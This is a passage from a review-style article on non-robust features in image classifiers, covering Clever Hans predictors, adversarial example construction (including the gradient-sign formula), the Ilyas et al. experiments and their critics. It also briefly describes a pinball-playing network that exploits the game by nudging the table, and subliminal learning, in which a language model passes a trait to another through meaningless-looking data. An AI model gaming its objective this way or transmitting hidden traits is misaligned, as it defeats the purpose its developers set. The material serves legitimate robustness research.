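# Non-robust and non-human features as reasons for correct predictions

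## Correct predictions, features and reasons

Non-robust and non-human features are patterns in data that help a machine-learning model predict correctly, but that people cannot see, would not use for the task, or could destroy with a tiny change to the input. Computer scientists have studied them since about 2013, at first mainly because they leave models open to attack. Philosophers took up the subject later because it bears on the old question of whether it matters how one arrives at a correct answer. Some hold that a model relying on such patterns is right for the wrong reasons, while others reply that its reasons are merely unfamiliar.

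### A classifier of photographs

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph, as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels, and outputs a category. A well-documented case involves the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, 9,963 photographs for a competition in recognising 20 kinds of object, including horses, cars and aeroplanes. Each photograph comes with a *label*, the answer that counts as correct. For the category "horse", the label is +1 if the picture contains a horse and −1 if it does not. Developers adjust the classifier's internal numbers on one part of such a collection, the *training data*, until its outputs match the labels well. They then measure its accuracy on photographs not used for this adjustment, the *test data*. High accuracy on the test data shows that the classifier has not merely stored the training photographs.

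It does not rule out much else, because training and test photographs usually come from the same *distribution*, which means the source of the data together with how often each combination of picture and label appears in it. Both sets therefore share any quirks of the source.

A *feature* is any function of the input that a model can use to predict, whether or not people have a word for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature f as a function that turns each input x into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the distribution is above zero, where y is the label, +1 or −1. A feature unrelated to the label averages zero, and the highest possible value is 1. For example, if half the photographs in a collection show horses, and only a fifth of the horse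 photographs and none of the others carry a printed credit line, the rescaled feature "has a credit line" equals 3 on the photographs with a credit line and −1/3 on the rest. Its average product with the label is one third, so it is useful even though it has nothing to do with horses.

Ordinary training distinguishes this feature from the shape of a horse's head only by how much each helps to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues point out that training gives ears and tails no priority over other patterns that predict the label equally well.

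The credit line example comes from a real study. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on the PASCAL photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique. The other was a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units whose connection strengths training adjusts. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. The researchers then divided each classifier's output score among the pixels and drew the shares as a heatmap. The neural network's largest shares were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a credit line.

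A heatmap only suggests what a model depends on, so the researchers also altered the pictures. Cutting the copyright tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's response but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". The competition's organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs often carried the tag, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) neither they nor the competitors noticed for years.

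Test accuracy could not have revealed the reliance on tags, because it counts correct answers and the test photographs had the tags too. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically sorted the heatmaps for whole categories, they found that the neural network also relied on an artefact. It identified some aeroplanes by the padding at the picture's edge, which software had added to make the image square and which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by eye.

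### Clever Hans

The "Clever Hans" in that title was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. With numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody had. In the addition tests, two people each whispered one number into his ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the total.

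Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of those in which he did not. Pfungst eventually found that the cue was a slight, unintentional upward jerk of von Osten's head when the taps reached the right number.

Hans answered correctly as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer, so Pfungst had to change the conditions to find out what the answers depended on. An *environment* is one set of conditions under which data are collected, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. A *spurious feature* is one whose link with the correct answer holds in some environments but fails in others that matter for the task. The head movement and the source tag are both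 spurious features. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists similar cases. Water is a spurious feature for recognizing boats because a boat may be on a trailer, and snow is one for telling wolves from huskies because both also appear where there is no snow.

### Two senses of "reason"

Someone who says "the model was right for the wrong reason" is making two claims, which need different evidence. The first is about the *operative reason*, the feature or computation that produced the answer, which can be discovered by tests such as cutting out a tag or putting blinders on a horse. The second is that this was not a *good reason*, meaning a feature or computation that properly supports the answer by some stated standard. A heatmap cannot provide that standard.

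Another example from Lapuschkin and colleagues shows how much the verdict can depend on that choice. They examined a neural network that played video pinball better than human players. It never used the flippers. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch indefinitely. Judged by the game's score, this is an excellent strategy, and the researchers grant that it is rational to exploit whatever the game allows. A real pinball machine, however, would tilt after a few such nudges. People can therefore agree on which computation produced the network's play and still disagree about whether it was a good one.

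Being right for the wrong reasons is also a well-known problem in the theory of knowledge. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the philosopher Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, yet few would call it knowledge, since the grounds have nothing to do with what makes it true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, epistemologists have long agreed that this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge. A classifier that outputs "horse" because of a tag, when there happens to be a horse in the picture, is only partly similar.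 Smith is right once, by coincidence, whereas a useful feature gives right answers at a steady rate as long as the distribution doesn't change. It is also unclear whether a classifier has beliefs or grounds. Vandenburgh (2023) avoids that difficulty by asking whether the people who use the model are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He argues that they are only if the model works well across counterfactual scenarios and bases its decisions on the right features. Experiments can at least partly test the first condition, but the second requires an account of what makes a feature right.

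### Adversarial examples

A person can see the features discussed so far once someone points them out. Attacks on networks revealed a different kind. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was very hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network labelled altered images of quite different things "ostrich". They called the altered inputs *adversarial examples*, meaning inputs that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a model changes its answer but a person would not.

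The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which adding a faint pattern to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" changed the label to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to explain the phenomenon.

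"Slightly" needs a number. Goodfellow and colleagues bounded the change pixel by pixel: no value in the image may move by more than a fixed amount ε, which mathematicians write as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. For the panda ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Within that limit they chose the change as follows. For each pixel value they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then moved it by the full ε in the harmful direction:

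x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error on input x with label y, θ stands for the network's parameters, and ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes of J, one for each pixel value.

Such a small change can have a large effect because an image has many pixels. In the simplest model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, a change of this kind shifts the total by ε · m · n, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel and m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Random changes mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, but computed changes a small fraction of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

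Goodfellow and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs with worst-case small changes so that it relies less on features that such changes can disturb. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size only cut it to 86.2%. The adversarially trained network was still confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

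Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these examples that even networks with excellent test results are not learning "the true underlying concepts" and have built "a Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data. They also argued, without appealing to human vision, that it is irrational for a classifier to treat two images differently when every change is smaller than the precision with which the camera or file records a pixel. This argument is persuasive for one pixel but less so for a hundred thousand, because a sum over many imprecise measurements can carry information that no single measurement does. Ilyas and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". In their view, the model uses signals that are really in the data, and people find its errors bizarre because they do not use those signals.

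### Fragile, imperceptible, unstable

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three properties that a feature can have separately.

A feature is *fragile*, or non-robust, if a small change to the input, within a specified bound, can remove or reverse the feature's correlation with the label. Ilyas and colleagues measure this by letting an adversary make the worst permitted change to each input before they average y · f(x). If the average is clearly positive without the adversary and negative with one, the feature is useful but non-robust. Fragility therefore depends on the bound, and a large enough bound makes features such as ears and tails fragile too.

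Whether a feature is *imperceptible* depends on the person. A *non-human feature*, in the wider sense, is one that people do not perceive or do not use for the task. A feature is *unstable* if its link with the label does not hold from one environment to the next, which depends on the world rather than on people.

The source tag is unstable but has neither of the other two faults. Anyone can see it, and shifting every pixel by one brightness step would leave it legible, though a particular classifier's way of detecting it might still be easy to disturb. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), points to colour vision for an example of a feature whose only fault is that people cannot perceive it. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in the retina. Many animals and a few people have four,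 and they see stark differences between colours that others cannot tell apart. If a fruit's ripeness showed only in such a difference, most people would miss it, yet the difference could be large and could hold in every orchard.

A fragile feature, meaning one that a small adversarial change can destroy, is not necessarily unstable across environments. The adversary computes that change from the network's own gradients, while changes in weather or camera arise independently of them. How well a feature holds up in a new environment must therefore be tested separately.

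The objection to Hans and to the tag-reading classifier was that they would fail in the cases that mattered. That objection does not apply to a feature that keeps predicting correctly. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a network that succeeds on a vast and poorly understood body of data by using features that generalise well, but that people can hardly recognise, if at all, and have no concept for. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues indicate that even some fragile features predict the labels of new, unaltered photographs. If a feature predicts correctly on new data, what is wrong with it, other than that people don't use it?

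## How fragile features were isolated and shown to predict

Nobody can point to a fragile feature in a photograph, so researchers have to show by experiment that such features exist. Every picture of a horse contains legs and ears along with whatever fragile patterns a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made new training images in which the robust and fragile features no longer go together, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs.

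### Usefulness before and after an attack

Their formal definitions add a threshold to each of the two averages described earlier. A feature f, rescaled as before, is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the average stays at γ or more after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

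E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature has a ρ well above zero but does not meet the second condition even with γ = 0.

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the measurements are independent and normally distributed. One, the wide measurement, has mean y and standard deviation 1. The other, the narrow measurement, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.03. The sign of the wide measurement matches the label 84.1% of the time, because its mean is one standard deviation from zero. The narrow measurement's mean is closer to zero, but it is more than three of its own standard deviations away, so its sign matches the label 99.96% of the time.

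If an adversary shifts each measurement by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the wide measurement's mean for y = +1 moves from 1 to 0.8, and its accuracy falls only to 78.8%. The narrow measurement's mean moves from 0.1 to −0.1, and its accuracy falls to 0.04%. Usefulness, as defined, drops from 0.71 to 0.57 for the wide measurement and from 0.96 to −0.96 for the narrow one.

Ordinary training favours the narrow measurement. In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which in the simplest version is the average of −y times the total. This loss depends on each feature only through E[y · f(x)], so it does not account for how far f moves when x changes slightly. The most accurate weighting of the two measurements gives the narrow one about 111 times the weight of the wide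 one. A classifier with these weights is right 99.97% of the time on unaltered inputs and 0.15% of the time under attack.

Adversarial training minimizes the largest loss on any allowed x + δ instead of the loss on x. The best weighting then assigns zero weight to the narrow measurement, and accuracy is 84.1% on unaltered inputs and 78.8% under attack. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is almost sixteen percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

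### Training images without the fragile features

Researchers can't remove a feature from a photograph by hand if they don't know what it looks like, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to define the features. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet, a larger collection that they sorted into nine broad groups of animals such as dogs, birds and crabs.

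To make the "robustified" training set, they trained a network adversarially and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as its features. These outputs are a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the answer. For each training photograph x, they picked another training photograph at random and gradually altered its pixels until its list nearly matched the list for x. They gave the altered photograph the label of x. Because they chose the starting photograph without regard to that label, anything left over from it should be useless for prediction, assuming the procedure changes only the features it targets.

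They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network to define the features. They measured the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

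| How the network was trained (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Under attack of size 0.25 | Under attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

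Ordinary training on the original photographs gives almost no resistance to attack, but the same training on robustified images gives a fair amount. Control images whose pixels were altered in the same way gave no resistance, so the alteration alone does not explain the difference. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method.

The robustified network is still far more vulnerable than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute some of this to the difference between robustified images and real ones, since under an attack of size 0.25 the network classified 62% of new robustified images correctly but only 48% of the original test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and propose a different explanation. They took a network trained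 on robustified images and used its features to construct another set of images. The new images mostly resembled their random starting pictures, as the control images do, which suggests that the network had gone back to using fragile features and that the robustified set reduces these features without removing them.

### Training images that look mislabelled

In the other experiment, the fragile features are the only reliable guide to the right answer. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues chose a different label, such as "ship" for a photograph of a horse. They computed a change of size at most 0.5 that made an ordinarily trained network output the chosen label, and stored the altered picture with that label. The altered pictures are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so they look mislabeled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the altered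 pictures and tested it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The set has two versions. In one, each target label is drawn at random. In the other, every category takes the label of the next one in the list, so all horses are labeled "ship" and all ships are labeled "truck".

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained on random labels classified 63.3% of the unmodified test photographs correctly and the network trained on fixed labels 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 original ImageNet categories are dog breeds. If the test images are spread evenly over those categories, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. However, no picture of a dog was labelled "dog" in the fixed-label set, so a network could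 not have reached 64.4% by repeating the most common training label.

The fixed-label result is stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. With random labels, the shape of a horse is uninformative because pictures of horses carry every label equally often. But if the computed changes happened to add a faint trace of a ship's outline to pictures labelled "ship", a network could learn from that outline, which is a robust feature. With fixed labels, the training set also contains thousands of plainly visible ships labelled "truck". A network that learned from shapes would therefore label the ships in the test photographs "truck", and only the fragile features lead to "ship". The network trained on fixed labels gave the correct answer for 43.7% of test photographs and the answer that fits the shapes for 16.2%.

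The pattern reversed when Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes with an adversarially trained network instead. Small changes rarely alter that network's answer, so they add little that predicts the target label. A new network trained on these images with fixed labels classified 5.8% of test photographs correctly and gave the answer that fits the shapes for 65.5%.

The experiment also addresses a weakness in the definitions. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that a robust, useful feature can be added to a fragile one unrelated to the label. The sum correlates with the label and an adversary can reverse that correlation, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. If all the useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 were like this, the computed changes would have altered only the fragile part, and training on them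 would not have helped with unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues give this reply, but they accept that no theory yet captures non-robust features precisely.

Another worry is that researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test photographs for so many years that their methods may suit those particular pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained on random labels scored 55% and the one trained on fixed labels 44%.

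### Repetitions, and a task where the features failed

Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelled experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. The random result is nearly the same as in 2019, while the fixed result is ten points lower but still more than three times chance. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, also used a convolutional network and got above-chance results with random labels on five collections of medical images. They note that vision transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, still need testing.

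Changing the task made more difference. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that distinguish one kind of object, drones, from everything else. They kept three small networks already trained on ImageNet fixed and trained only a final part to make this distinction. They then relabelled the images at random as "drone" or "not drone", altered each to match its new label, and trained new classifiers on the result.

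Attacks of the kind and strength used in 2019 had no effect on these classifiers. Lau and colleagues had to let every pixel value change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range from dark to bright, to make performance almost random. When the permitted change was 0.25 or 0.5, two of the three networks produced fragile features that predicted the new labels of other altered images almost perfectly. Features from the third network, EfficientNetB0, predicted these labels no better than chance. On the original images, all the new classifiers performed at chance when the permitted change was 0.5 and somewhat better when it was smaller.

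A classifier can therefore rely on features that are both fragile and useless for its task. The near-perfect scores on altered images also show that a network can learn to recognise the marks an attack leaves without learning anything about drones, which is why Ilyas and colleagues were right to test on untouched photographs.

The drone study, however, is only a limited counterexample to the 2019 result. Adversarial examples were puzzling because the changes were so small, and the study moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The fixed parts of the networks had also learned their features from ImageNet, so it is unsurprising that some were irrelevant to drones. The study still shows that researchers cannot infer a feature's usefulness from its fragility and have to check it for each task and network.

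### Why one altered picture fools several networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning a picture altered to fool one network also fools others with a different design or different training photographs. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the data, since errors that were accidents of each network's own training would be unlikely to transfer. If fragile features are patterns in the photographs, networks trained on samples from the same source will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses such a feature will mislead every network that uses it.

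They tested this with the fixed-label images, whose fragile features came from a ResNet-50. They trained networks of five designs on those images and measured their accuracy on unaltered photographs to estimate how readily each design learns the ResNet-50's features. They then trained networks of the same designs normally and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The designs that had learned more from the fixed-label images were also fooled more often. This supports the explanation, though only five designs were tested. The explanation also fits the finding in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) that networks could not learn to classify well from adversarial examples built not to transfer.

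Similar weaknesses might come from how networks store features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a network often represents more features than it has independent dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. In small artificial networks, the transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. They also trained vision transformers on photographs and found that attacks on them had the predicted structure. They present this explanation as a complement to those based on the data, since correlations in the data help determine how the features are arranged.

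Both accounts predict that networks trained on similar data will share weaknesses, so transfer alone cannot show which is right. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also suggest that overlap could explain the mislabelled experiment. In their view, a new network can learn from the computed changes because those changes activate interfering mixtures of individually useful parts of the network. They did not test this suggestion.

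### Geometry and the choice of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem about a case simple enough to analyse completely. The inputs come from two normal distributions, one for each label. The distributions have opposite means and the same spread, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A classifier learns the means and the spread from the data and assigns each new input to the more likely distribution.

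Such a classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, called the Mahalanobis distance, so a step in a narrow direction counts for more than an equally long step in a wide one. In the example above, a shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for the wide measurement and nearly seven standard deviations for the narrow one. The adversary's changes are measured by ordinary straight-line distance, in which the two shifts are equal. An adversary can therefore do great damage with small changes by moving points in the narrow directions.

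The theorem gives the exact amount by which the attack raises the classifier's loss. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data is spread equally in every direction, because the data's measure of distance and the adversary's then agree up to a scale factor. Vulnerability in this model is thus a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the distance measure people chose for the adversary.

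A second theorem describes adversarial training in the same setting. The classifier learns the correct means, but its estimate of the spread blends the true spread with one that is equal in all directions. It overestimates the spread in narrow directions and so gives them less weight. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to imposing a prior, an assumption that does not come from the data. They add that robustness does not always reduce accuracy, and give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

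### In what sense the phenomenon is human

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because people choose which changes count as small. They argue that nobody should be surprised when a classifier uses predictive features that happen to be fragile by that standard. They also conclude that no explanation of a model's answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on such features, and that making a model robust and interpretable requires building human preferences into its training.

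A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after someone shifts its pixel values by two brightness steps, so "ship" is the wrong answer whoever is judging. People chose the measure of similarity, but that choice isn't what makes the answer wrong, so the phrase doesn't mean that the errors are errors only by human standards.

The 63.3% accuracy measures how much a new network can learn from fragile features when nothing else in its training images predicts the label, so it does not show how much a normally trained network relies on them when it can also use features such as ears and tails. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not apply to every adversarial example, and Nakkiran's adversarial examples are an exception.

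The CIFAR-10.1 scores are also only weak evidence that fragile features remain predictive in new environments, because its collectors meant the test set to resemble the original.

In these experiments, Ilyas and colleagues found fragile features only through trained networks, never directly in the photographs. They computed changes to the photographs that shifted a particular network's output, then showed that other networks could learn from those changes.

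## Whether the fragile features belong to the data or to the network

Features that researchers can find only through trained networks might be quirks of those networks rather than patterns in photographs. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, several of which offered other explanations or counterexamples. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied by distinguishing two "worlds". In World 1, an attacker exploits a network's reliance on something that does not predict the labels of natural photographs, perhaps because the network had too little training data. In World 2, the attacker reverses a feature that does predict those labels. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if every adversarial example came from World 1, a network trained on the mislabelled images would have learned to rely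 on something useless and would have failed on untouched photographs.

They also accept that some adversarial examples may come from flaws, and that the data may not be the only cause, because only certain network designs might learn a given predictive pattern. Saying that a fragile feature belongs to the data can therefore mean that it predicts labels, that most networks would learn it, or that its fragility comes from the photographs. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

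### Copying the first network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the second network may only have copied the first through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs until it behaves similarly. Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 until it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly. He then used it to label all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with the first network's wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

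In a more extreme test, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then identified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the tiny computed changes in the 2019 experiment were unnecessary for this kind of learning, since the labels alone can carry information about the first network.

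Engstrom and colleagues agree that the second network copies something from the first, but say that it copies features, as their own hypothesis holds. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second network that learns this association will do better than chance on real frogs, because frogs often appear against green. They add that the second network can't have copied the first one's connection strengths, since their experiments worked even when the two networks had different designs.

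This reply is convincing about prediction, because a faithful copy of a useless rule would be useless on new photographs. In Wallace's own two-dimensional example, by contrast, the second network did copy an accident. He gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on the first one's adversarial examples. The second network got 23 of the 32 original points right, but neither network could have beaten chance on new points, because the labels were random. The fixed-label images of 2019 also rule out the way Wallace's second network learned. Their labels follow a rule (every horse becomes "ship"), so the labels contain no information about the first network's mistakes, and whatever the second network learned about real ships had to come from the altered pixels.

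In one case involving language models, the copied property does seem to belong to the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the *subliminal learning* experiments of Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a "teacher" model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and sometimes starts answering questions about its favourite animal with enthusiasm for cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens mainly when teacher and student started out as the same model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

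On either account, a student acquires the trait from the numbers only if it is suitably similar to the teacher. By contrast, networks of several designs learned from the mislabelled images, and they could then classify photographs that the first network had never altered. So although subliminal learning shows that meaningless-looking data can transmit a model's peculiarities, it is a poor analogy for the 2019 experiment.

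### Visible features in faint form

The fixed-label images were also a precaution against faint traces of robust features in the computed changes. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. If the assigned labels are random, the feature's average product with the label starts at 0 and the attack raises it to 0.1, enough for a network to learn from. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature would still lead a network to the wrong answer.

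Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten features, each a weighted sum of pixel values, from an adversarially trained linear classifier and trained new classifiers on these alone. The classifier trained on the images with random labels reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. The one trained on the images with fixed labels reached 6.8%. (Goh compares the first figure with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the result for Restricted ImageNet, not the 63.3% for CIFAR-10.) So robust features account for part of the random-label result, possibly a larger part than Goh found, because a deep network could extract traces that a linear classifier misses. He found no such leakage in the fixed-label images and considers it plausible that fragile features account for most of that result.

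What might a fragile feature look like? In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh studied linear features because their fragility has an exact formula. If a feature has weights a, an attack of size ε changes its usefulness to

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖ / σ

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the photographs. A feature is thus fragile when the photographs vary little in its direction. For the narrow measurement in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.96 − 0.2/0.104, or −0.96.

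Goh applied this to trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, taking as features the main directions in which the photographs vary. The fine-grained features were more fragile but also less useful, and no single feature was both clearly useful and fragile. But he could construct such a feature in two ways. A "containment" mixes a robust useful feature into a fragile one, as described earlier. An "ensemble" adds up many fragile features that are each nearly useless. For example, if a hundred independent measurements with normally distributed noise each match the label 54% of the time, the sign of their sum matches it about 84% of the time.

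Goh considers ensembles closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and notes that no concise definition yet separates them from containments. Ensembles are also hard to assign to either the data or the network, because the weak correlations exist in the photographs, but a classifier has to combine them into one strong feature.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many fragile features are small parts of things people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call these features "entangled" with robust ones, unlike statistical artefacts unrelated to the animal. To test this, they trained classifiers on mislabelled images, where only fragile features help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifiers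 should have done no better than chance.

With random labels they did better, scoring 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10. Leakage could explain that result, so the fixed-label version matters more. In that version, they scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but 22% to 24% on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where guessing would give 11%. This evidence depends on the robustified images being free of fragile features, which the results of Crawford and colleagues make doubtful. Entanglement is therefore plausible for the animal pictures but not well established. If it is right, a fragile feature in a picture of a dog detects a pattern that belongs to the dog, but people don't recognise the network's way of detecting it.

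### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that the outcome of the mislabelled experiment depends on how one computes the adversarial examples. He trained ten extra ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes that made the attacked network output the chosen label while the other ten kept giving the correct one. If L is the error of a network on an image, this means minimising

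L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The resulting images fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time, about as often as ordinary adversarial examples did. But they made a freshly trained network output the chosen label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary ones.

He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of image. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 33.2% of test photographs correctly. For another 27.3%, it gave the next category in the list, as a network that had learned from the visible shapes would. A network trained on the images built not to transfer classified 2.8% correctly and gave the next category for 70.8%, because the shapes were all it could learn from in those images.

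Nakkiran also built a task in which he thinks the data contain no fragile features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the labels. Pixel changes of 0.01 were then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so its fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

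Nakkiran argues that the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues can't separate fragile features that belong to the data from those that belong to the network, because for every robust feature, some fragile function agrees with it on all the data. Under that definition, every dataset has fragile features, and which of them matter depends on the functions that networks actually learn. Engstrom and colleagues welcome his examples as real cases of World 1, in which adversarial examples exploit directions irrelevant to classification. They reply that they claimed only that fixing such flaws will not make adversarial examples disappear.

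If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it would be useful to know how common each is. Crawford and colleagues use the term *adversarial bugs* for those that exploit a peculiarity of one trained network, and propose to identify them with retrained copies. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design on the same data, starting from different random weights. Let F(x) be the copies' average output for a photograph x, a list of probabilities for the categories, and let x′ be the altered photograph. Their measure is

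JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ

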